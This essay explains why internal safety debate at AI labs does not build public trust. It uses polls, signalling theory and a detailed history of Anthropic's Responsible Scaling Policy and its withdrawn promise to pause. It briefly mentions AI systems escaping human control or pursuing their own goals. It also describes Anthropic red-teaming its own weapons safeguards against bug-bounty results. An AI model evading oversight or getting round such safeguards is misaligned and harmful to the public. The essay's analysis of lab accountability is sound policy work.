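# Why private safety discussion inside AI labs does not earn public trust

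## What outsiders can learn from what a lab says

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many people who work in them think the systems could do serious harm, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and they talk about this constantly in meetings, on internal chat channels and among friends. Very little of this talk reaches outsiders in a form that would help them tell a careful company from a careless one, which helps explain why most of the public doesn't trust the companies.

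Most private safety discussion inside AI labs is informal safety deliberation. It follows no fixed procedure and isn't required before a model is released. It leaves no public record, so outsiders can't check who objected. It also doesn't bind the company, which can release a model even if the staff agree that it shouldn't. A committee that had to vote before each release and send its minutes to a regulator would not count as informal.

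Outsiders can see a lab's published policies and test results, its executives' interviews, whether its products arrive on time, and any documents that leak. Now and then an employee leaves and talks, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. But outsiders can't see how frank the internal arguments were, whether anyone with authority listened, or whether the arguments changed any decision. Even a complete leak of the chat logs might not settle that last point. If a model ships two months late, the staff may have won an argument about safety, or the engineers may have found a bug. A company can show the deliberation itself (transparency in process) or give its reasons after it has decided (transparency in rationale), but either way it usually picks what to show.

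### What the polls measure

The most direct recent measure of trust is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults released on September 30. Seventy-four percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all and 29% who answered "not so much." Twenty-four percent had some trust or a lot, including 3% who had a lot. Eighty-six percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. Support for standards was higher than the share with little or no trust, so at least some people who trust the leaders also want outside standards.

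Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned a survey that found only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops and how people use it. That was the lowest figure for any institution listed in the survey, the company's first *Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The finding is easier to believe than most corporate research because a company has no obvious motive to invent a result that puts its own industry last.

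The 24% and 15% figures come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show a change over time or a contradiction. Quinnipiac asked about trust in certain people, and Anthropic asked who should make decisions. Someone can trust a chief executive a fair amount and still not want chief executives deciding things for everybody.

Wording matters even more in the Morning Consult polling that *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents. In May 2026 the polling company showed 1,048 American adults a list of statements about US AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy", but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% agreed with neither. On a question about who will use AI responsibly, AI companies scored a net −14 (the share saying yes minus the share saying no) and the federal government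 −28, which reverses the order in Anthropic's survey. When Morning Consult asks whether people trust a particular brand "to do the right thing", the leading AI brands on average get slightly more trust than distrust, though nearly three quarters of respondents have no opinion of Anthropic.

The claim that "three quarters of Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies" fairly reports the answers to one poll question. The public thinks poorly of these leaders as a group but has hardly considered them individually. Other polls measure trust in different things, and headline writers tend to conflate them. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. In a February poll for the Economist, reported by YouGov (2026), 58% had little or no trust in AI itself.

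This picture also applies mostly to the United States and Britain. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons don't like the big AI companies, though tobacco and gambling firms do far worse in YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. On Laughlin's figures, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has a net trust score of 18 in the United States and 11 in Britain, but 73 in India and 80 in Nigeria.

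### Trust and trustworthiness

A rise in measured trust would not necessarily be good news. Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* records, but here it means an outsider's willingness to rely on an institution. Trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that reliance. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate is full of talk about trust but rarely addresses trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily measure trust, but their results are almost no guide to trustworthiness, because people often misjudge who deserves trust, in both directions. Investors, including some professionals, gave billions to Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles, which was more dangerous than the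 vaccine.

The aim, then, should be trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", as O'Neill put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, rather than simply more trust. If a careless lab won more trust by hiring a better advertising agency, the public would be worse off, because more people would be relying on something unsafe.

To place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. In daily life they often have some, such as knowing which neighbour returns tools. When a large institution does work they can't follow, they have to find indirect evidence. O'Neill pointed out that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, so a careless lab has every reason to talk exactly as a careful one does.

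O'Neill (2002) was also sceptical of what people tell pollsters. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, she argued that expressing mistrust takes no effort, and that a better test is what people do when they have a choice. People who really mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. By that test, Americans trust AI more than they say they do. Laughlin reported that the share who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after average trust in the leading AI brands began to fall in October 2025.

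But O'Neill herself noted a limit to the test, which is that nobody can opt out of a public harm. A person who mistrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but that won't protect them if someone else uses a badly guarded model to start an epidemic. People's use of a chatbot is therefore decent evidence that they expect useful answers, but we can infer little from it about whether they think the company is careful with catastrophic risks. O'Neill also considered stated opinions weak evidence in such cases, but there is little other evidence available.

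It also matters who is being asked to trust the labs. The general public sees headlines, advertisements and perhaps a chatbot, and has no time to read a two-hundred-page safety document. Policymakers can demand documents and change the law, but they often depend on the companies for technical information. Specialists who follow AI safety read the documents, and many know people inside the labs, so they hear about some of the informal discussion second-hand, though how much a friend's assurance should count is a separate question.

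AI experts and the public also start with different expectations of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of American AI experts expect AI to do good in medical care over the next twenty years, compared with 44% of the public. For school education, the figures are 61% and 24%. These figures cover AI experts in general, not safety specialists, and they measure optimism about AI rather than trust in a company. Still, gaps this large are a reason not to assume that what reassures one group will reassure another.

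The public can't do much with raw material. O'Neill pointed out that reported trust had fallen during twenty or thirty years of increasingly strict accountability, and suspected this was partly because the new systems produced information ordinary people couldn't use. Most people need someone else to read it for them. An independent intermediary is a body that checks an institution on outsiders' behalf and does not depend on it for pay, access or permission to publish. Few bodies that examine AI labs fully meet this definition.

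### How much a statement should move an outsider

A small calculation shows the trouble with "we debate safety seriously". All the numbers in it are made up for illustration. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain lab is careful. Careful labs nearly always say that they debate safety seriously; put the probability at 0.95. Careless labs say it nearly as often, with probability 0.90, since it's free and sounds good. The lab says it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the lab is careful is now

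(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%.

The statement was probably true, and it moved the outsider by one percentage point. Now suppose the lab does something expensive, which 40% of careful labs would do and only 5% of careless ones. Starting again from 30%,

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.120 / 0.155 ≈ 77%.

How far each piece of evidence should move an outsider depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for the statement and 0.40/0.05, or 8, for the act. It would take 39 independent statements of this kind to move an outsider as far as the one act does, and remarks by employees of the same company are not independent.

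The same arithmetic explains why every lab says it debates safety. Making the claim barely raises the outsider's estimate, but omitting it would lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%. Because every lab makes the claim, it is uninformative. Failing to take the expensive step lowers the estimate less, to 21%, because in this example most careful labs don't take it either.

The final estimate also depends on the starting one. A specialist who begins at 60% ends at 92% after the expensive act, while a suspicious voter who begins at 10% and interprets the act the same way ends at 47%. The voter may well interpret it differently, though. If the outsider who began at 30% suspects a publicity stunt, and thinks 30% of careless labs would do the same, the act raises the estimate only to 36%. Nobody publishes the true frequencies, so people argue about the numbers that go into the formula, and much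 of that argument is about motives.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and silence

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it requires no sacrifice from the speaker and an honest or a dishonest party could make it equally well. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message that nobody can check, and then the receiver acts. How much the message can convey depends on how far apart the two parties' interests are.

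Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions equal to the danger, and the lab wants them lower by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the restrictions and its own ideal. If b were zero, the lab could report the exact danger and the regulator could believe it. At b = 0.1, the regulator can't trust an exact figure because the lab would understate it. The lab can credibly say at most whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator sets restrictions at 0.35 if it hears "below" and 0.85 if it hears "above". A lab whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, midway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Labs with models on either side of 0.7 do best by telling the truth. Once b reaches 0.25, the regulator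 can learn nothing from what the lab says.

This is why a conversation can be very informative inside a lab but much less so outside it. Two engineers who both want to avoid hurting anyone have a b near zero, so they can tell each other what they think. When the company repeats the substance of their conversation to a regulator or a newspaper, b is larger, and the listener has to discount what the company says. Americans seem to do this already. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers a June survey of 1,690 adults about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third weren't sure.

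Acts can inform where words can't, as Michael Spence showed in a 1973 paper about hiring. Employers can't see ability directly. But if a degree is harder going for less able students, the able ones will get it and the others won't find it worth the trouble, and then the degree tells employers something even if the course taught nothing useful. Applied to labs, the condition is

cost to a careful lab ≤ benefit of winning outsiders' belief < cost to a careless lab.

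Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a lab, in whatever units. Letting inspectors in costs a careful lab 4, mostly in staff time, and a careless lab 15, because of what the inspectors would find. Careful labs let them in and careless labs don't, so outsiders can tell them apart. If a lab could instead be believed by giving 8 to a university for safety research, both kinds would make the gift, and outsiders would learn nothing. If the gift had to be 12, neither would make it. To be a costly signal, an act must cost a party without the claimed quality more than that party would gain by being believed. Real cases are never this clear-cut, which is why the example above had 40% and 5% rather than all and none.

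Most discussion of AI and costly signals borrows from research on rivalry between states, where the worry is that threats and promises will be misread. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this research to AI, and one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models. The paper defines a costly signal somewhat differently from Spence, as a statement or action that the sender would suffer a political, reputational or financial loss by backing down from, and it distinguishes four kinds.

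- Tying hands: a public commitment in front of an audience that can punish a retreat, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: a price that the sender pays from the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price that falls due later and keeps falling due, as with continuing verification of AI systems or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres.
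- Reducible costs: a price that the sender pays up front and can recover over time depending on what it does next. Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, is one of CSET's examples.

These four signals don't look equally useful when judged by Spence's condition. A testing facility is a sunk cost, and a careless lab spends about as much on one as a careful lab does, so it shows that the company has money and takes the subject seriously enough to spend some. Tying hands is a stronger signal if breaking the promise would really hurt the lab. A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders can expect the speaker to keep because they would detect a breach and the breach would hurt the speaker. Anthropic's promise to pause development under certain conditions, which it later withdrew, is an obvious case to test against that definition. Installment costs seem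 the most promising of the four, at least where they involve verification, because a careless lab has to keep hiding things from people who keep looking. They also produce verifiable claims, which somebody other than the speaker can check against evidence.

CSET warned that signals can be misread. Companies may count costs differently from governments, and some signals are costly by accident. An outsider who sees a lab give up revenue can't necessarily tell whether the lab made a sacrifice, made a mistake or had a product nobody wanted.

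Outsiders can also learn from a lab's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, explained why buyers should assume the worst of a seller who could easily prove that a product is good and doesn't. Suppose five labs have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each can publish its score for free, and none can fake one. If they all stay silent, outsiders assume each lab scores the average, 50, so the labs at 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent labs average 30, so the lab at 50 publishes. That lowers the average to 20, so the lab at 30 publishes too. Only the lab at 10 is still silent, and outsiders can tell from its silence that it is the worst.

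The argument holds only if publishing puts little burden on the lab and outsiders can check the result, know that the lab has the information, and are paying attention. AI labs can often say, with some justification, that the first condition fails. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the November 2024 US election, Miles Brundage noted that the information a developer would need to show may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Brundage set a high standard, under which outsiders should be able to believe that the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves steal the means to cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning deliberate harm and would show visible signs in good time if that changed. In Brundage's view, no testing of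 models before release had come near meeting this standard. Brundage's proposed remedies included neutral auditors who could vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence behind it.

A lab can have good reasons not to publish its internal chats. They are full of trade secrets and security details, staff would stop speaking freely if they expected strangers to read them, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the published set was complete. Refusing to publish them is therefore not an admission of wrongdoing. Silence looks much worse on a narrow factual question, such as whether an outside evaluator tested a model before release and for how long, because the lab could answer in one sentence and the evaluator could confirm it.

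### Two other explanations of the distrust

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a different explanation for public distrust of AI companies, one that has little to do with evidence about safety. In a long post on X in August 2026, partly reproduced by Willison (2026), Amodei denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view and called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Amodei argued that ordinary people have suspected companies, governments and the tech industry for decades of looking for new ways to cheat them, and now suspect AI of the same. Amodei did not think marketing would fix this, writing that "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," and that the fairest criticism of the industry was that it hadn't yet delivered. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei would keep speaking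 honestly about risks in the meantime, on the grounds that it is right in itself and no worse for credibility than avoiding the subject.

In Anthropic's survey, trust in the federal government was only five points higher than trust in AI companies, so low trust isn't unique to AI. The roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home, and who presumably benefit most from it, trusted the companies more than others did. But most of them were also early adopters of technology, who may have been more favorable to the companies from the start. Despite their greater trust, they didn't want less oversight, with 74% supporting government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of the public.

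Independent experts scored 43%, so the distrust isn't indiscriminate. People appear to distinguish between those with something to sell and those without. Laughlin ranks product categories by average distrust among people who know the brands, and prescription medicines, whose makers already produce cancer drugs, are marginally more distrusted than AI, at 25.9% against 25.5%. A cure for cancer would show that a lab is competent, but not that it is honest about its models' dangers.

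The opposite diagnosis is that the companies talk about safety too much. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argued that calling your own company the safe one reminds customers that there is something to fear. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijacking and bomb threats. Then in December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe". Gioino saw Anthropic making the same mistake with a television commercial that showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones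 while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, at first thought it was satire.

Gioino's most useful observation is that talk of catastrophic risk impresses engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who take it for diligence, but frightens everybody else. That is plausible, and it would explain why people inside the field overrate how reassuring they sound. But Gioino relies on an analogy and doesn't measure how Anthropic's warnings affected anyone's opinion of the company. The claim also fits poorly with Laughlin's figures, in which 33% of Americans said AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk and only 13% said they are upfront about it. If the public has heard a lot of safety talk, most of it hasn't come across as candid. Neither frightening warnings nor undelivered cures easily explain the public's distrust, given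 that people in India and Nigeria trust ChatGPT even though the cures haven't arrived there either and the warnings are easy to find online.

Airlines could drop safety from their advertising because other people were attending to it. Government inspectors certify aircraft, official investigators publish the causes of crashes without needing the airline's consent, and the law still requires crews to explain the exits before every flight. If AI labs stopped talking about safety, there would be far less outside oversight and required disclosure to rely on.

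## Anthropic: open debate among staff and a withdrawn promise to pause

In a February 2026 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, 2026). Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour, working from a three- or four-page document that covers product strategy, geopolitics and the rest of the AI industry. Much of the staff attends, in person or by video. He takes questions at the talk and answers more during the week on the company's Slack, where he also posts his own thoughts.

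Amodei said he wants "a reputation of telling the company the truth", which means admitting problems and avoiding the "defensive communication that often is necessary in public". He said a leader can be "entirely unfiltered" with colleagues the company trusts.

This probably does build trust among the employees who attend. An employee who hears that a project is in trouble can ask its team about it over lunch. After a year, that employee has heard roughly 26 talks and can compare Amodei's predictions with what happened.

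Outsiders can't make any of these comparisons. They have only Amodei's word that he is candid inside the company, and a chief executive who wasn't candid could say the same thing. He has also admitted that public communication often has to be defensive, which gives anyone who believes him a reason to discount his other public statements. Internal documents occasionally leak, as one of Amodei's memos did around the time of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but readers can't tell how typical a leaked document is.

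It is also hard to know how much of this is debate, since a leader who talks for an hour and then takes questions may or may not change his mind. Quiroz-Gutierrez compared Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater and encouraged staff to criticize their seniors. Some critics of Dalio's method think it can make employees more guarded. At least one former Anthropic employee was not persuaded by the company's direction. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

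### The promise of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic gave outsiders something firmer than a description of its culture by publishing the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it will handle catastrophic risk as its models grow more capable. The policy was based on if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) later explained. If a model's capabilities passed a certain level, for example if it could give someone enough help with biology to make a dangerous weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what models at those levels would be like.

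*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In its note on the October 2024 version of the policy, the company said it was still committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It also committed to update the policy regularly. Both commitments stayed in every version up to 2.2, which came out in May 2025, so for more than two years the policy included a promise to pause and allowed Anthropic to revise that promise.

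Anthropic activated the policy's ASL-3 standard in May 2025. To meet it, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers for dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and now works on Anthropic's, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the RSP. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared reason to do it.

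Anthropic also loosened the policy several times before the big change. In October 2024 it admitted to a few small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It responded to the missed deadline by extending it to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard needn't cover sophisticated insiders. The company gave a plausible technical reason each time, but anyone who followed the changelog could see that when its practice didn't match its policy, it sometimes changed the policy.

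### What staff said in private

Specialists also got information from people they knew at the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company.

Habryka had gone to them because he thought Anthropic had promised not to advance the state of AI capabilities and had broken that promise. Many employees disputed this. He says that in almost every conversation they contrasted whatever vague things people might once have said about capabilities with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Some told him that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but he says none told him that it would apply only if other companies adopted something similar.

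Other critics say Amodei assured early investors that the company wouldn't advance the frontier. By November 2026, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, while conceding that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Karnofsky couldn't recall hearing such promises first-hand, and he was surprised at how few specifics critics had offered about who promised what to whom. Habryka said that Karnofsky himself had always been clear and consistent with him.

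Both men may be reporting honestly, and nobody can settle the matter now. A private assurance has no agreed text. "The RSP binds us" could mean that the company will stop if its safeguards aren't ready, or that it will follow whatever the current version of the document requires. Two people can leave a conversation with different promises in mind and not find out for years. There is usually no witness, so if they later disagree, they have only their memories to rely on. An engineer who tells a friend that the company will pause does not sit on the board, may have changed jobs by the time it matters, and will probably lose only the friend's good opinion if the assurance turns out to be false.

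Specialists are more exposed to this problem than the public is. Someone who has known an engineer for ten years can judge quite well whether the engineer is sincere, but can easily mistake that sincerity for strong evidence of what the board will do three years later under commercial pressure. Hearing the same thing from a dozen employees adds little, because they have all been to the same talks and read the same internal posts. If the company's shared understanding is wrong, they will all be wrong too, and a strong internal culture makes such shared errors more likely.

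Only a small group of people heard these assurances, and one critic says that some of them chose careers because of what they heard. When the RSP changed, voters who had never heard of it lost nothing they had been counting on.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The new version dropped the general promise to stop until safeguards were adequate. It split the old commitments into things Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

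The difference is clearest at the highest threshold, where AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at that point make a strong argument that even the best-resourced thieves, including those backed by top-tier states, couldn't use stolen models to become much more dangerous. Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its AI development that other AI systems will search for problems, test its models' behaviour regularly, and publish reports. These are useful, but a company could do all of them and still fall far short of the recommendation.

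Some of the promise to delay survives in an appendix, in terms that depend on competitors. It uses the phrase "highly capable" for a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, covers these situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
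- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the situation the company says it is most worried about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic promises no delay there. The second commitment also lapses if one competitor is careful but secretive, since Anthropic then lacks strong evidence. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Under the old policy, that uncertainty mattered less because Anthropic had to stop whenever it couldn't show that its own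 safeguards were adequate. It now has to stop only if it has good evidence about other companies, so a lack of information has become a reason to continue rather than pause.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it makes its case about how dangerous its current models are and what it does about the danger. In some circumstances, it must also submit the report to outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals with dates, and publicly grades itself against them.

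One of those Roadmap goals, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for getting past Anthropic's own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty, a program that pays people to find such weaknesses. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic said it had moderate confidence of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. The deadline, the standard of comparison and the confidence stated in advance make this goal much easier to check than a statement that staff take safety seriously, but Anthropic chose the goal, did the comparison and judged the result itself.

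Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. In version 3.1 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which was already true and did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

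Until version 3.4, Anthropic promised a complete Risk Report to every employee with regular clearance. It now promises the complete report to at least 200 people, or 8% of the roughly 2,500 employees it had in June, and a lightly redacted one to the rest. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Those reasons may well be sound, but the change means that even employees increasingly have to rely on a smaller group of colleagues.

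Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated research to require an increase in the overall pace of AI progress. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace as easy discoveries ran out, and AI tools doubled it back to where it was, the company would not count the threshold as crossed. It argued that progress in such a case might well continue steadily instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch acceleration.

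None of these revisions restored the general promise to pause, and on December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, and no one outside the company's structure has to agree.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. People often summarize Anthropic's reason as "competitors didn't follow", which is only partly right, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP.

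Anthropic gave three further reasons in February. First, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Second, some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to call for might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had described the strictest of its security standards, aimed at the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Third, the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist.

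Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and he began pushing for the rewrite the following month. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and critics of the change raised the family's financial interest in the company. He saw no plausible way to reach the higher levels of security in the time available except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore set off consequences that he considered dire for both the company and the world. He argued that this put assessors under constant pressure to say that the model was below the line or that the safeguards were good enough, and that removing the consequences would make it easier to be honest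 about the risk.

This argument is serious, and it is awkward for the company because if the old policy gave assessors a reason to find less danger, outsiders should be more suspicious of what Anthropic concluded under it. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. The pressure to find less danger was probably mild in this case. Crossing the threshold would have required, among other things, a written case about the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and Anthropic published such a report anyway. But a reader in early February could not have known that someone who worked on the policy believed it distorted the company's judgment.

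Events in the autumn give Karnofsky some support. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and in a draft of its prospectus it warned that it might soon meet the threshold for AI research. Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that on November 10 Anthropic amended the draft to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

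So Anthropic declared the threshold crossed once doing so no longer meant it might have to stop. Karnofsky predicted this, but it is a single case, and a company about to sell shares also had legal reasons to disclose. The declaration alone does not trigger the first commitment on the list above. Anthropic now expects to have highly capable models, but the commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and Amodei himself describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

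Unlike the conversations that Habryka described, a prospectus has a fixed text that anyone can read, and investors can sue if it is misleading.

### Broken promise or announced revision

Karnofsky rejects the charge that Anthropic broke its word. He says he would have expected a wholly new kind of policy to change drastically, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal of RSPs. He says the hope was to push companies to work faster on safeguards and to give governments something to build on. When METR introduced RSPs in 2023, it suggested that companies could include an exit clause in case others raced ahead. According to GovAI, the first RSP also committed Anthropic to regular updates, which supports his case. Anthropic also changed its policy before any model had reached the highest levels, which is more open than waiting until one did and then ignoring the policy.

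Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever the condition approaches. He thought Anthropic should have said from the start that the RSP was an internal policy, published for transparency, and not a promise about the future. Another critic accepted that everyone expected revisions, but thought people had expected adjustments to the safeguards and few would have predicted that Anthropic would drop the if-then structure itself.

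Anthropic's own words weaken the idea that its promise was always conditional. In version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that the previous version had committed it to making its models acceptably safe even if competitors didn't do the same. Karnofsky wishes the original hadn't given such a strong impression of being a unilateral commitment.

"Announced revision" also slightly overstates how much notice Anthropic gave, because the company published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year by then, during which the company issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, both with the promise to pause still in them. This wasn't dishonest, since one adviser's proposal isn't a decision and the board could have rejected it. Some people outside the company may also have heard early, because Karnofsky collected private feedback on drafts. But everyone else who relied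 on the text in 2025 was relying on a promise already in dispute inside the company.

On balance, Anthropic followed the document's rules for changing it but broke the promise that Habryka says its employees described to him. The people who feel betrayed relied mainly on that promise.

A simple comparison shows why the promise was always going to be weakest where it mattered most. A company that can rewrite its own commitment will keep it, on commercial grounds, as long as

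cost of keeping the promise < cost of rewriting it.

Rewriting the policy took Anthropic a year of staff time and drew a good deal of anger from people whose opinion it cares about. Suppose that burden is 10, in made-up units, and the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards is 4. The company keeps its word because that is easier than rewriting the policy. If the next level would mean stopping for years, a burden of 100, the company rewrites the policy. Outsiders who watched it meet ASL-3 in 2025 learned that it would accept a burden of 4, but they could easily have mistaken this for evidence that it would accept 100.

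By the earlier definition, the RSP was a credible commitment to do things that were fairly easy for Anthropic. Anthropic could have made it credible for harder things by making the policy more difficult to loosen, for example by agreeing that no loosening would take effect for a year after publication, or by giving an outside body a veto. Karnofsky would object that this ties a company to rules that may turn out to be foolish, and he has a point, because Anthropic did misjudge in 2023 how clear the thresholds would be. But outsiders can't rely on a rule that a company may drop as soon as following it becomes difficult.

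Laws now address part of this problem. California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and critics of version 3.0 pointed out that the two state laws also require companies to follow them. Regulators can therefore enforce these frameworks, although the companies still write them.

### A delay that nobody had promised

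On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up the promise, Amodei said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, which is how well it does what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

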